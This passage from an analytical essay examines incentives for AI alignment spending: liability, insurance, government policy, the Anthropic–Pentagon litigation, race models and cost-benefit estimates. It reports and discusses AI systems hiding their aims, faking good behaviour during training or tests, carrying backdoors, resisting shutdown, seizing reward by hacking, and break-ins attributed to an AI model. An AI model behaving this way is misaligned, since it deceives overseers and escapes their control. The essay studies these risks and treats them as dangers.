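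Liability also fails when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and could eliminate the risk for $2 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society gains from the precaution. But the owners can lose at most $100 billion, so their expected loss is only $1 billion, and they would rather take the risk than spend the $2 billion. Courts could partly correct this by awarding extra damages after smaller accidents that might easily have been much worse, so that the company pays before a catastrophe happens.

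Liability doesn't work for a disaster that leaves nobody to sue or no court to sue in. If an AI system permanently took control from people, compensation would be irrelevant. Future generations also can't sue over lives they never got to live. Liability therefore gives companies the weakest reason to prevent the outcomes of hidden misalignment that worry people most.

### What insurers and reputations can add

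Insurance can give a company a reason to reduce a risk before anything goes wrong. Insurers charge more for a building without sprinklers, so the owner has a reason to install them even if there is never a fire. An insurer could similarly offer cheaper cover to a business whose AI agents had passed demanding tests. The insurer would then be examining questions about the agents that the business might not know how to ask.

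Insurers have shown some reluctance to cover this risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An exclusion leaves the business to pay for any harm itself, which gives it more reason to be careful if it understands the risk. But the exclusion also removes an insurer that might have inspected the system.

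Insurers have good reasons to be wary of AI. They usually set prices using long records of similar losses, which don't exist for new kinds of AI. They also rely on accidents being mostly independent. If 10,000 businesses use the same faulty model, their insurer might receive 10,000 claims at once. No insurer has enough money to cover a global catastrophe, so even in a very good insurance market, premiums wouldn't reflect the largest risks.

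A company's reputation can suffer without a lawsuit or even a victim. In February 2023 an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. The mistake harmed almost nobody, and investors were probably worried mainly that Google was falling behind Microsoft. Still, the episode shows that the penalty for a visible failure can be far greater than the harm. The penalty can also be far smaller, as when Anthropic faced some jokes about marketing after three real break-ins in 2026.

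A bad reputation may hurt AI companies more through their staff. In September, Sam Altman suggested that rival companies might coordinate a voluntary pause, and Siddiqui described viral warnings from former researchers and resignations at OpenAI as part of the background. Aschenbrenner had expected employees to apply pressure. They are unusually well placed to do so because they can see problems that customers miss, and the best researchers are hard to replace.

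However, most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies themselves. If disclosure hurts a company's reputation more than silence does, companies will look less hard for problems and publish less about the ones they find. The mild reaction of customers in 2026 may therefore have done some good by making honesty less damaging to companies.

### Governments respond, but set few limits

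Governments responded to the incidents, though more slowly than Aschenbrenner's comparison with covid might suggest. Anthropic's October disclosure prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). In September, leaders from more than twenty countries had called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

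Some binding rules already existed by May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from that month, documents how the company manages catastrophic risks, as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires, and summarises its safety measures under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a leading developer. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, enough to matter to its managers. But companies can comply by assessing and reducing risks in ways that regulators find adequate. They don't have to show that a model has the aims it should have, which nobody can currently do.

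In September, OpenAI proposed something closer to what Aschenbrenner imagined when it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents *safety cases*, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal that the company cannot yet meet. If governments made real safety cases a condition of training, better evidence about hidden aims could become very valuable.

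The Paris Call of November 2026 did not go nearly that far. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, lists Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands among its backers, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories say their ambition is "to lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption". Like Aschenbrenner, they treat safety as something that makes wide use of AI possible.

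The companies promised to have ways to shut their systems down, to allow outside testing "where appropriate", and to share alerts about serious incidents. But the declaration contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a signatory could keep its promises and still release a model that another signatory considered too dangerous. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked effective enforcement.

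So far, Aschenbrenner has been right that people would become alarmed, but too confident about the effects. Doubts about how models behave delayed at least one important model and interrupted a lot of training, yet Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same week as the Paris Call. Companies also kept selling their systems after Christiano published his estimates of the risk. Those estimates are disputed, and they cover AI in general rather than any single product. But Aschenbrenner expected society to demand confidence that AI was safe, and disagreement about the risk doesn't provide that.

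His forecast could still come true, because he was mainly writing about AI far beyond human ability and expected the reaction to grow with the danger. Governments would have to be willing to stop a company that hadn't made a convincing case for safety, and able to stop its competitors too, but neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call.

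## Whether alignment makes a state stronger

A government that fears falling behind a rival may hesitate to stop its own AI companies, even if it is very worried about their models. But it may also want aligned AI for its own use, and armed forces have a lot of money to spend. If alignment helps a state defend itself, the argument that alignment matters only for the long-term future could be wrong about national security, even if it is right about profit.

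### What a state could gain

The most obvious benefit of alignment is that weapons and software do what commanders intend. A drone should attack the tank its operators chose, and an intelligence summary should contain what the sources reported. Armed forces can test much of this in exercises, so it mainly requires competence and behavioural alignment.

Alignment could also protect a state against loss of control. A military AI with its own aims might behave well in every exercise and later ignore an order or resist being shut down, as in the scenario from Christiano's lecture. Exercises help much less here, because such a system could pass them. For protection, the state needs motivational alignment, or safeguards strong enough to contain a system that lacks it.

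An advantage over rivals is a separate benefit that doesn't follow from the other two. If both sides learn to make reliable drones, neither gains on the other. Protection against loss of control is even harder for one state to keep to itself, because an AI that escapes from a laboratory in one country can do damage in all the others. Even a state that aligns its own systems perfectly is still exposed to its neighbours' mistakes, and its care partly protects careless states too. This is the same externality that discourages companies from paying for alignment.

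### The missile on the launch pad

Some people go further and argue that misaligned AI gives a state no advantage at all. *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) makes this argument. It is an essay by the Center for AI Policy, a US group that wanted mandatory outside testing of the most advanced models.

The essay is partly a response to Aschenbrenner, who suggested that the country with the best superhuman AI would gain a decisive military advantage because billions of automated scientists would invent new technology for it day and night. The center replied that misaligned scientists would be useless or worse. If the United States asked a misaligned AI to hack enemy servers, the AI might hack American servers instead, to take control of its own reward. If it asked for power plants, the AI might steal most of the electricity to keep itself running. The center compared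 such an AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad, and concluded that it wouldn't matter if China built a misaligned AI first.

Part of the argument concerns obvious faults, such as chatbots inventing peace treaties. Generals don't need to be persuaded to keep nuclear weapons out of the control of an AI that sometimes confuses North Korea with Italy. Such mistakes also have more to do with competence than with aims. By Christiano's definition, an AI that tries to identify North Korea and gets it wrong is still aligned.

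The rest of the argument does cover hidden misalignment. An AI that could do a decade of military research in a few months would be cleverer than the people training it. The center thought there was a large risk that such an AI would tell its trainers what they wanted to hear during training and pursue its own goals afterwards. It also pointed to evidence that training a model to stop behaving dishonestly can teach it to hide the dishonesty instead. If this is right, it would undermine the argument that alignment matters only for the long-term future, because the harm would fall on the state that built the AI, perhaps while the officials who ordered it were still in office.

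But the missile is a poor comparison for an AI that hides its aims. When a missile explodes on the launch pad, everybody sees it and the army stops buying it. An AI with hidden aims would be more like a missile that hits its target in every test and throughout the first years of a war. It would give its owner a real advantage during those years. An official deciding whether to deploy it would have to weigh that measurable advantage against a danger they could only guess at.

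The center was also wrong to suggest that it wouldn't matter if China built advanced AI first. One of its examples is an AI that designs biological weapons and releases plagues in the country that built it. Because plagues cross borders, the United States would have a strong interest in China's AI being well aligned, and perhaps even in helping to align it. Better alignment of China's AI would make the United States safer without giving it an advantage over China.

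### AE Studio's fighter aircraft

In February 2025, AE Studio made a more commercial version of the argument, written to convince policymakers in Washington that alignment would help American companies compete. Vice President JD Vance had just used a summit in Paris to shift attention from AI safety to AI opportunity.

AE Studio's main comparison is between aligned AI and the F-16 fighter. A group known as the Fighter Mafia wanted a light aircraft, designed around a theory of how pilots can best use speed, height and agility in combat. Military leaders thought this was naive and preferred heavier fighters with more weapons. The F-16 outperformed those aircraft, and air forces around the world bought it for its performance, whether or not they cared about the theory. AE Studio expects aligned AI to succeed in the same way once it performs better and makes more trustworthy decisions.

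The comparison with aircraft works well for visible reliability. An air force can measure how tightly an aircraft turns and fly it against a competitor. It can run similar trials of an AI that reasons more accurately or follows instructions more exactly. Most of AE Studio's ten papers are about improvements of this kind. But an air force can't run a similar trial to find out what a model would do if nobody could stop it.

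The F-16's later history is less encouraging. The US Air Force added radar and ground-attack equipment that the Fighter Mafia hadn't wanted, which made the aircraft heavier. It kept the parts of their idea it found useful and dropped the rest. An army could easily do the same with alignment, adopting methods that make an AI follow orders and ignoring those that might reveal whether it is only pretending to follow them.

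AE Studio's policy proposals do more to address this than its comparison does. It suggested that governments offer grants, computing credits or preference in contracts to companies that use the best alignment methods or publish evidence of testing new ones. It also wanted public funding for neglected ideas, modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds risky research. Governments can fund research in these ways even if they can't see hidden faults in the finished product. But AE Studio also proposed that computing centres on federal land set aside part of their capacity for "capability-friendly" alignment research, the kind companies already have the most reason to fund.

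### What the Pentagon asked for in January 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, took almost the opposite view in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told commanders that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy was one of three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation that the department issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

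Hegseth didn't define "alignment", and the word appears nowhere else in the memo. He may have meant whether models do what people want, which is the most natural reading in a document about AI. Or he may only have meant that offices shouldn't wait until all their plans match. The sentence comes in a passage about how quickly the department adopts new tools, and the memo uses "aligned" and "aligns" to mean agreement with government policy. Either way, he went on to order officials to measure how fast projects deploy AI, but not how well the AI is aligned.

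In the rest of the memo, Hegseth asked for models that give truthful answers without ideological "tuning" and have no usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Officials had 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity and 180 days to start putting "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Although Hegseth didn't describe these requirements as alignment, an AI that tells its users the truth and carries out their lawful orders is well aligned with them, at least in its behaviour. He didn't discuss whether an AI might only appear to do this.

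Hegseth also wanted the department to be able to use the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and created a monthly board that could waive any requirement not set by law. There is a good case for some of this, because slow procurement can leave soldiers with worse equipment than the enemy, and people who try a tool and report back within days will find its visible faults quickly. But 30 days isn't long to find a hidden fault, given that Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of the break-ins carried out by its own model.

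How much misalignment a military can tolerate also depends on what the AI is doing. The strategy covers agents for office work as well as agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Somebody can correct an agent's mistake on a travel claim the next day, so it would be silly to delay that software for months, but an attack on the wrong building is irreversible. The memo applies the same general judgement about speed and alignment to both kinds of agent.

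Congress may provide some restraint. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that the House and Senate committee versions of the 2026 defence bill directed the department to develop ways of governing AI and to set up teams to oversee and assess models. These teams could make a big difference if they had the power to refuse a model. But the bills also directed the department to bring commercial AI into its work, so the teams would be under pressure to approve it.

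### Governments that pay for alignment research

Hegseth presented his strategy as following the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. That plan contains a good military argument for alignment research. Developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The White House warned that this unpredictability could make advanced AI difficult to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and recommended that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, control, and robustness to hostile inputs.

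Such a programme would be useful within the period that any defence ministry plans for. An officer who can't predict what a system will do in an unfamiliar situation may refuse to rely on it, even if it has done well in exercises. Tools for understanding a model could reveal hidden aims as well as ordinary mistakes. The plan is therefore evidence that states have a use for research that goes beyond good observable behaviour.

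The plan and the January strategy don't strictly contradict each other, because a government can use imperfect systems while paying researchers to improve them. But the plan didn't set a budget for this research, and officials who have 30 days to deploy a model under the strategy can't wait for DARPA to learn how it works.

The British government has funded alignment research more directly. In July 2025, its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers, with partners including Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Canada's AI safety institute. Geoffrey Irving, by then the institute's chief scientist, called alignment urgent and under-resourced. He warned that very capable misaligned systems could act in ways people could not control. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million, and the first grants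 had gone to 60 projects.

This is a security institute paying for protection against loss of control, which we wouldn't expect if alignment mattered only for the long-term future. But the fund is small. In the month it opened, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the Pentagon's work, roughly ten times as much as the whole fund. Much of the research Britain pays for will presumably be public, so it may make Britain safer without giving it a lead over other countries.

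### Why a race makes everyone less careful

A government that fully understands the danger may still neglect it. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple model to show why. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

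The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team that wins without a disaster gets 1. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus a number that Armstrong and his colleagues call *enmity*. An enmity of 0.5 makes a rival's safe victory worth 0.5, halfway between a disaster and the team's own safe victory, and an enmity of 1 makes it as bad as a disaster.

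Suppose two countries know each other's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. The leader would like to choose a safety level of 0.8. But the follower could then win by choosing slightly less than 0.5, which would give it nearly a 50% chance of a prize worth 1. If it let the leader win, it would have an 80% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, or only 0.4 on average, so it would cut its own safety and overtake.

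To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.6. The follower would now have to go below 0.3 to win, and letting the leader win is already worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to it, so it has nothing to gain. With two teams, the general rule is:

**leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1**

| Leader's advantage | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
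| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |

A race is more dangerous when it is closer and when the countries care more about who wins. In the closest race in the table, the leader gets 0.2 on average and the follower 0.1. If both had committed to full safety, each would have got five times as much, 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower, but neither can safely be careful unless it trusts the other. Armstrong and his colleagues also found, surprisingly, that the danger tends to rise as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

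This is a serious problem for the Center for AI Policy's argument. In the model, a misaligned AI is worthless to the country that builds it, and both countries know this. They take the risk anyway because being careful could mean losing to the other side. So explaining the danger to generals may achieve little unless they also have reason to think their rivals will slow down.

The model is very simple, and its percentages aren't forecasts. It treats every precaution as a delay. Alignment work that makes a system perform better would count as capability instead, and a race would encourage it. Countries would cut whatever work doesn't help them finish first, which is likely to include much of the research on hidden aims.

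In the model, governments also have a reason to reduce the delay that safety precautions cause. If research halved that delay for both countries, the leader in the closest race could choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%. This could justify spending on projects like DARPA's and Britain's even for a government that does not intend to slow down.

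### Aligned with the developer or the army

A military AI has to satisfy both the company that trains it and the armed forces that use it. They usually want the same things, but in early 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon ended up in court.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the history of the dispute in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

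Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for each. He thought Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. That argument concerns whether weapons do what commanders intend, and a cautious general might have agreed with it. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. An AI that did exactly what officials wanted could therefore still endanger citizens, because it would make the state more powerful at their expense.

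On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge in California later noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

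Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government later conceded that no law allowed the ban on contractors. On 3 March, Hegseth made the formal designation, relying on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that they were "very close".

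### Two rulings on the same designation

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law concerns sabotage and subversion | No |
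| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that the law was aimed at covert acts, while Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. The Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had no reasonable basis for suspecting sabotage.

The appeals court in Washington reached a different result. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority didn't doubt that Anthropic had noble intentions, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the court read "manipulate", a key word in the law, as meaning only to arrange, operate or control something skilfully. CCIA,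 a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that the ruling lets the government treat ordinary licence terms as security threats.

Judge Karen Henderson disagreed with the majority. She thought the law covered intentional subversion and deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

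The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought the government was retaliating against a critic, while the appeals court thought the government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

The dispute is unresolved, and Anthropic has defeated one designation but remains subject to the other. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Later that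 month, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### When the developer is the security risk

The Pentagon mainly argued that a developer's influence over its model can itself be dangerous. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also described Claude as a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

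Anthropic had a good answer to the first worry. Once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude, that version doesn't change, and Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The government did not rebut this evidence in the California case, and instead argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

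The same shift happened in Washington. At a May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the idea of a kill switch and focusing on the model's unpredictability, while the government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In September, Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon couldn't avoid this by keeping an old version because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

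This complicates Hegseth's demand for speed. Each new version gives the developer another chance to change how the model behaves. A department that wants each one within 30 days depends more on the developer's good faith than a department that takes a year to examine it.

A commander does have reason to worry about a supplier with its own views. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a company creates uncertainty in military operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of a vital system. Michael claimed Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. If so, that would be a terrible arrangement in an emergency. But an army can solve that problem by buying from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do so.

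Buying from another developer doesn't solve the problem of hidden aims. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Any developer could, in principle, train a model to pass the army's tests and then serve the developer in a crisis. Such a model would be aligned with its developer but not with the army. A company planning this would presumably accept every contract term, so Anthropic's open objections are not much evidence that it was more dangerous than other suppliers.

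Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, and had not explained why those tests would miss hidden biases. They might miss them because models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. If the Pentagon takes that possibility seriously, it should want research that could reveal a model's aims without relying on the developer's word. Any state that buys AI from a private company would benefit from such research, and one that buys it from abroad would benefit even more. This is a stronger national-security case for studying hidden misalignment than the exploding missile, because it applies to contracts governments are signing now.

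The Pentagon has mostly focused on things it can see. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the same meeting where he threatened to ban it. In April, news reports suggested that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model despite the designation. An AI company would learn from this that it can lose a government contract over an open restriction and win one back with an impressive model. It would have much less reason to expect the Pentagon to pay extra for a model with no hidden aims, since the Pentagon can't reliably identify one.

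## What people alive today stand to lose

If an AI with hidden aims killed most of humanity, its victims would include Pentagon officials, AI executives and their customers, even if none of them could have recognised a safer model. The argument that alignment matters only for the long-term future leaves out this selfish reason to care about it. Economists have a standard way of estimating what that reason is worth.

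### The price of a small risk

Economists look at what people pay to reduce small risks, such as by buying a smoke alarm, or at the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The *value of a statistical life* is then $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

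Cutting one person's risk of death by one percentage point is therefore worth:

**$10,000,000 × 0.01 = $100,000**

For 330 million Americans, that comes to $33 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. This is a rough extrapolation, because a percentage point is 100 times the reduction in cases like the smoke alarm, and most people don't have $100,000 to spare. But even if the sum is ten times too high, the true figure is still over $3 trillion, without counting foreigners or anyone not yet born.

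### What governments should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use this method to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their risk estimates for the next 100 years from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, an engineered pandemic at 3% and full-scale nuclear war at 5%. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is steady. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

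Shulman and Thornley propose a set of precautions that includes AI safety research, safer laboratories, arms control, and a system that searches wastewater for new pathogens. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save an average of 181,500 American lives. They value each life at a cautious $7 million, discount the total by 7% a year for ten years, and estimate the benefit at $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit to them alone, about $517 billion, exceeds the cost.

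The weakest step is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining all the ways the world might be, given what we know, and claiming that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This fairly modest claim rests on judgement rather than measurement, and their best guess for the reduction is five times higher.

Shulman and Thornley would spend most of the money on preventing pandemics and up to $10 billion on AI safety and governance. By their arithmetic, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. It is hard to be sure that AI safety research would achieve even this, but ruling it out would take a lot of pessimism about the research.

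The 80% figure is for a catastrophe in 2035. If it came in 2100 instead, most of the people saved would be those not yet born today, so the case for prevention would depend much more on future generations. People who expect dangerous AI sooner therefore have less need of longtermism to justify work to prevent it.

Shulman and Thornley do think some precautions are worth having mainly for the far future. Their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. They call it a *pure longtermist good* because it would do little for most people alive today. Research that stops an AI from taking over could save everyone, but the long-term-only argument in effect treats research on hidden misalignment as if it were a refuge.

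A government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations would spend far more than cost-benefit analysis supports. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would soon vote it out. Shulman and Thornley argue that the extra spending wouldn't make humanity much safer, because cost-benefit analysis already supports the best precautions and each additional one reduces the risk by less. Suppose a pathogen has a 1% chance of causing human extinction. If safer research and early detection would each halve the risk, the first one adopted removes 0.5 percentage points, but the second removes only 0.25.

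One critic denied that longtermism has to demand such extreme sacrifices, and pointed out that on many moral views it is especially bad for a generation to end humanity, for reasons that concern the past as well as the future. The reply was that cost-benefit analysis is meant to set a standard for what governments should fund, and that people are welcome to use longtermist arguments to get governments to meet it. This seems a sensible compromise, because the two sides can disagree about how much the far future matters and still agree that governments currently spend too little.

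### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) considers AI by itself, starting with a comparison to covid. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in lost economic activity in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. This shows that people will accept large costs to avoid a risk of this size, though Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

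In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction that arrives in ten years. Without any spending, the risk is 1%. Spending can lower it to 0.5% at best, and a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. Each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The person is entirely selfish and places no value on future generations.

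With these assumptions, Jones calculates that it would be best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending per year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
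| The risk arrives in 20 years instead of ten | 10.2% |
| Future people, equal in number to those alive today, also count | 29.5% |

Caring about future people nearly doubles the best amount to spend, but even a purely selfish society would spend a great deal. One per cent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley put the world's spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. They rely on an estimate for 2020, and companies and governments have surely spent more since, but the gap is very large.

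Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which he chose the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. But it was zero in 33% of them, usually because the risk was very low or because spending did little to reduce it.

Those zeros matter because nobody knows how well the spending would work. In the main case, by Jones's approximation, the first dollar buys about $3 worth of safety. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the first dollar would buy 60 cents' worth, and it would be better to spend nothing. The $100,000 sum measures what a successful reduction in risk is worth, not whether spending would achieve one. A company could spend $1 billion on a tool for detecting hidden aims and save nobody because a scheming AI can fool it.

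The risk Jones considers also includes people misusing AI, for example to design a virus deadlier than smallpox, so only part of the money would go to alignment research. Still, the results make it hard to defend spending almost nothing on alignment unless the danger is tiny or the research is nearly hopeless.

### Why a company can't send the bill

Suppose an AI company discovers a training method that lowers everyone's risk of being killed by AI by 1 in 100,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, this is worth $100 to each American and $33 billion to all of them combined. The company can't collect the $33 billion because the method protects everyone equally, including people who cancel their subscriptions and people who have never used AI. A customer might value the protection at $100 and still refuse to pay an extra dollar for it.

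The method may also do little good unless rival companies use it. The company that invented it could share it with them, but would then lose any advantage the invention had given it. Liability can make a company pay for some of the risks it creates, but not for a disaster so severe that no courts remain. Jones describes the externalities of AI companies' decisions as "huge" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

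The people who run the company also have their own survival at stake, whether or not customers pay for the method. If 1,000 executives and major shareholders each valued it at $100, it would be worth $100,000 to them in total. They are probably rich, so suppose they would each pay 100 times as much. The total would then be $10 million, still a tiny fraction of $33 billion. An executive who is frightened enough might spend far more, particularly if most of the money belongs to other shareholders.

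The same sum can be done for a single researcher who is deciding whether to work on alignment. Suppose the researcher has a 5% chance of lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe by five percentage points, and values their own life at $6.5 million. The benefit to the researcher is:

**0.05 × 0.05 × $6,500,000 = $16,250**

Someone who chose a doctorate on a $35,000 stipend over a fairly ordinary software job would give up about $440,000 over five years, according to one 2023 estimate. A selfish researcher would take the software job. This comparison is generous to alignment, since it assumes a 5% chance of lowering the whole world's risk by five percentage points, which very few people have.

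The answer changes somewhat if the researcher cares about other people. If they have 150 friends and relatives and value each of those lives a tenth as much as their own, that adds $243,750, which is still not enough. If they valued all 8 billion people as much as themselves, the same work would be worth about $130 trillion to them. An AI company could solve the problem by paying alignment researchers as much as it pays everyone else, but it would need a reason to do so.

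Governments can tax everybody to pay for alignment research, but somebody has to persuade them first. Shulman and Thornley point out that most people would benefit from a safer world, but anyone who works toward one bears a large share of the burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit. Politicians also have little to gain from preventing disasters that voters rarely think about.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes why, in theory, a higher risk of extinction makes people less willing to invest in preventing it. People who expect to die can still provide for the future through their children, but not if they expect humanity to die out. The more likely extinction seems, the more they would rather enjoy their money now than invest it in something that pays off later, including preventing extinction.

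### Would the far future miss us?

One utilitarian critic of the usual case for AI safety thinks alignment's benefit is much clearer for people alive today than for the far future. Most people badly want to stay alive, so AIs that shared human preferences would protect them. Its benefit to the far future is less certain, at least for a *total utilitarian*, who wants as much welfare as possible and doesn't mind which species has it. This view challenges the long-term-only argument, which assumes that alignment does the most good in the far future.

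The critic's main point is that AIs that killed or replaced us might build a civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone could leave the Earth without one. The AIs' civilisation might contain an enormous number of beings whose lives went well, and a utilitarian can't count this as a total loss just because none of them would be human.

This matters only if the AIs could have experiences, or at least preferences that count morally. The critic thinks they plausibly could. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive worm, so consciousness may arise fairly easily in complex minds. Many theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a computer might process it the same way. Aligned and unaligned AIs would also learn from similar human writing, so there is no obvious reason to expect only the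 aligned ones to be conscious.

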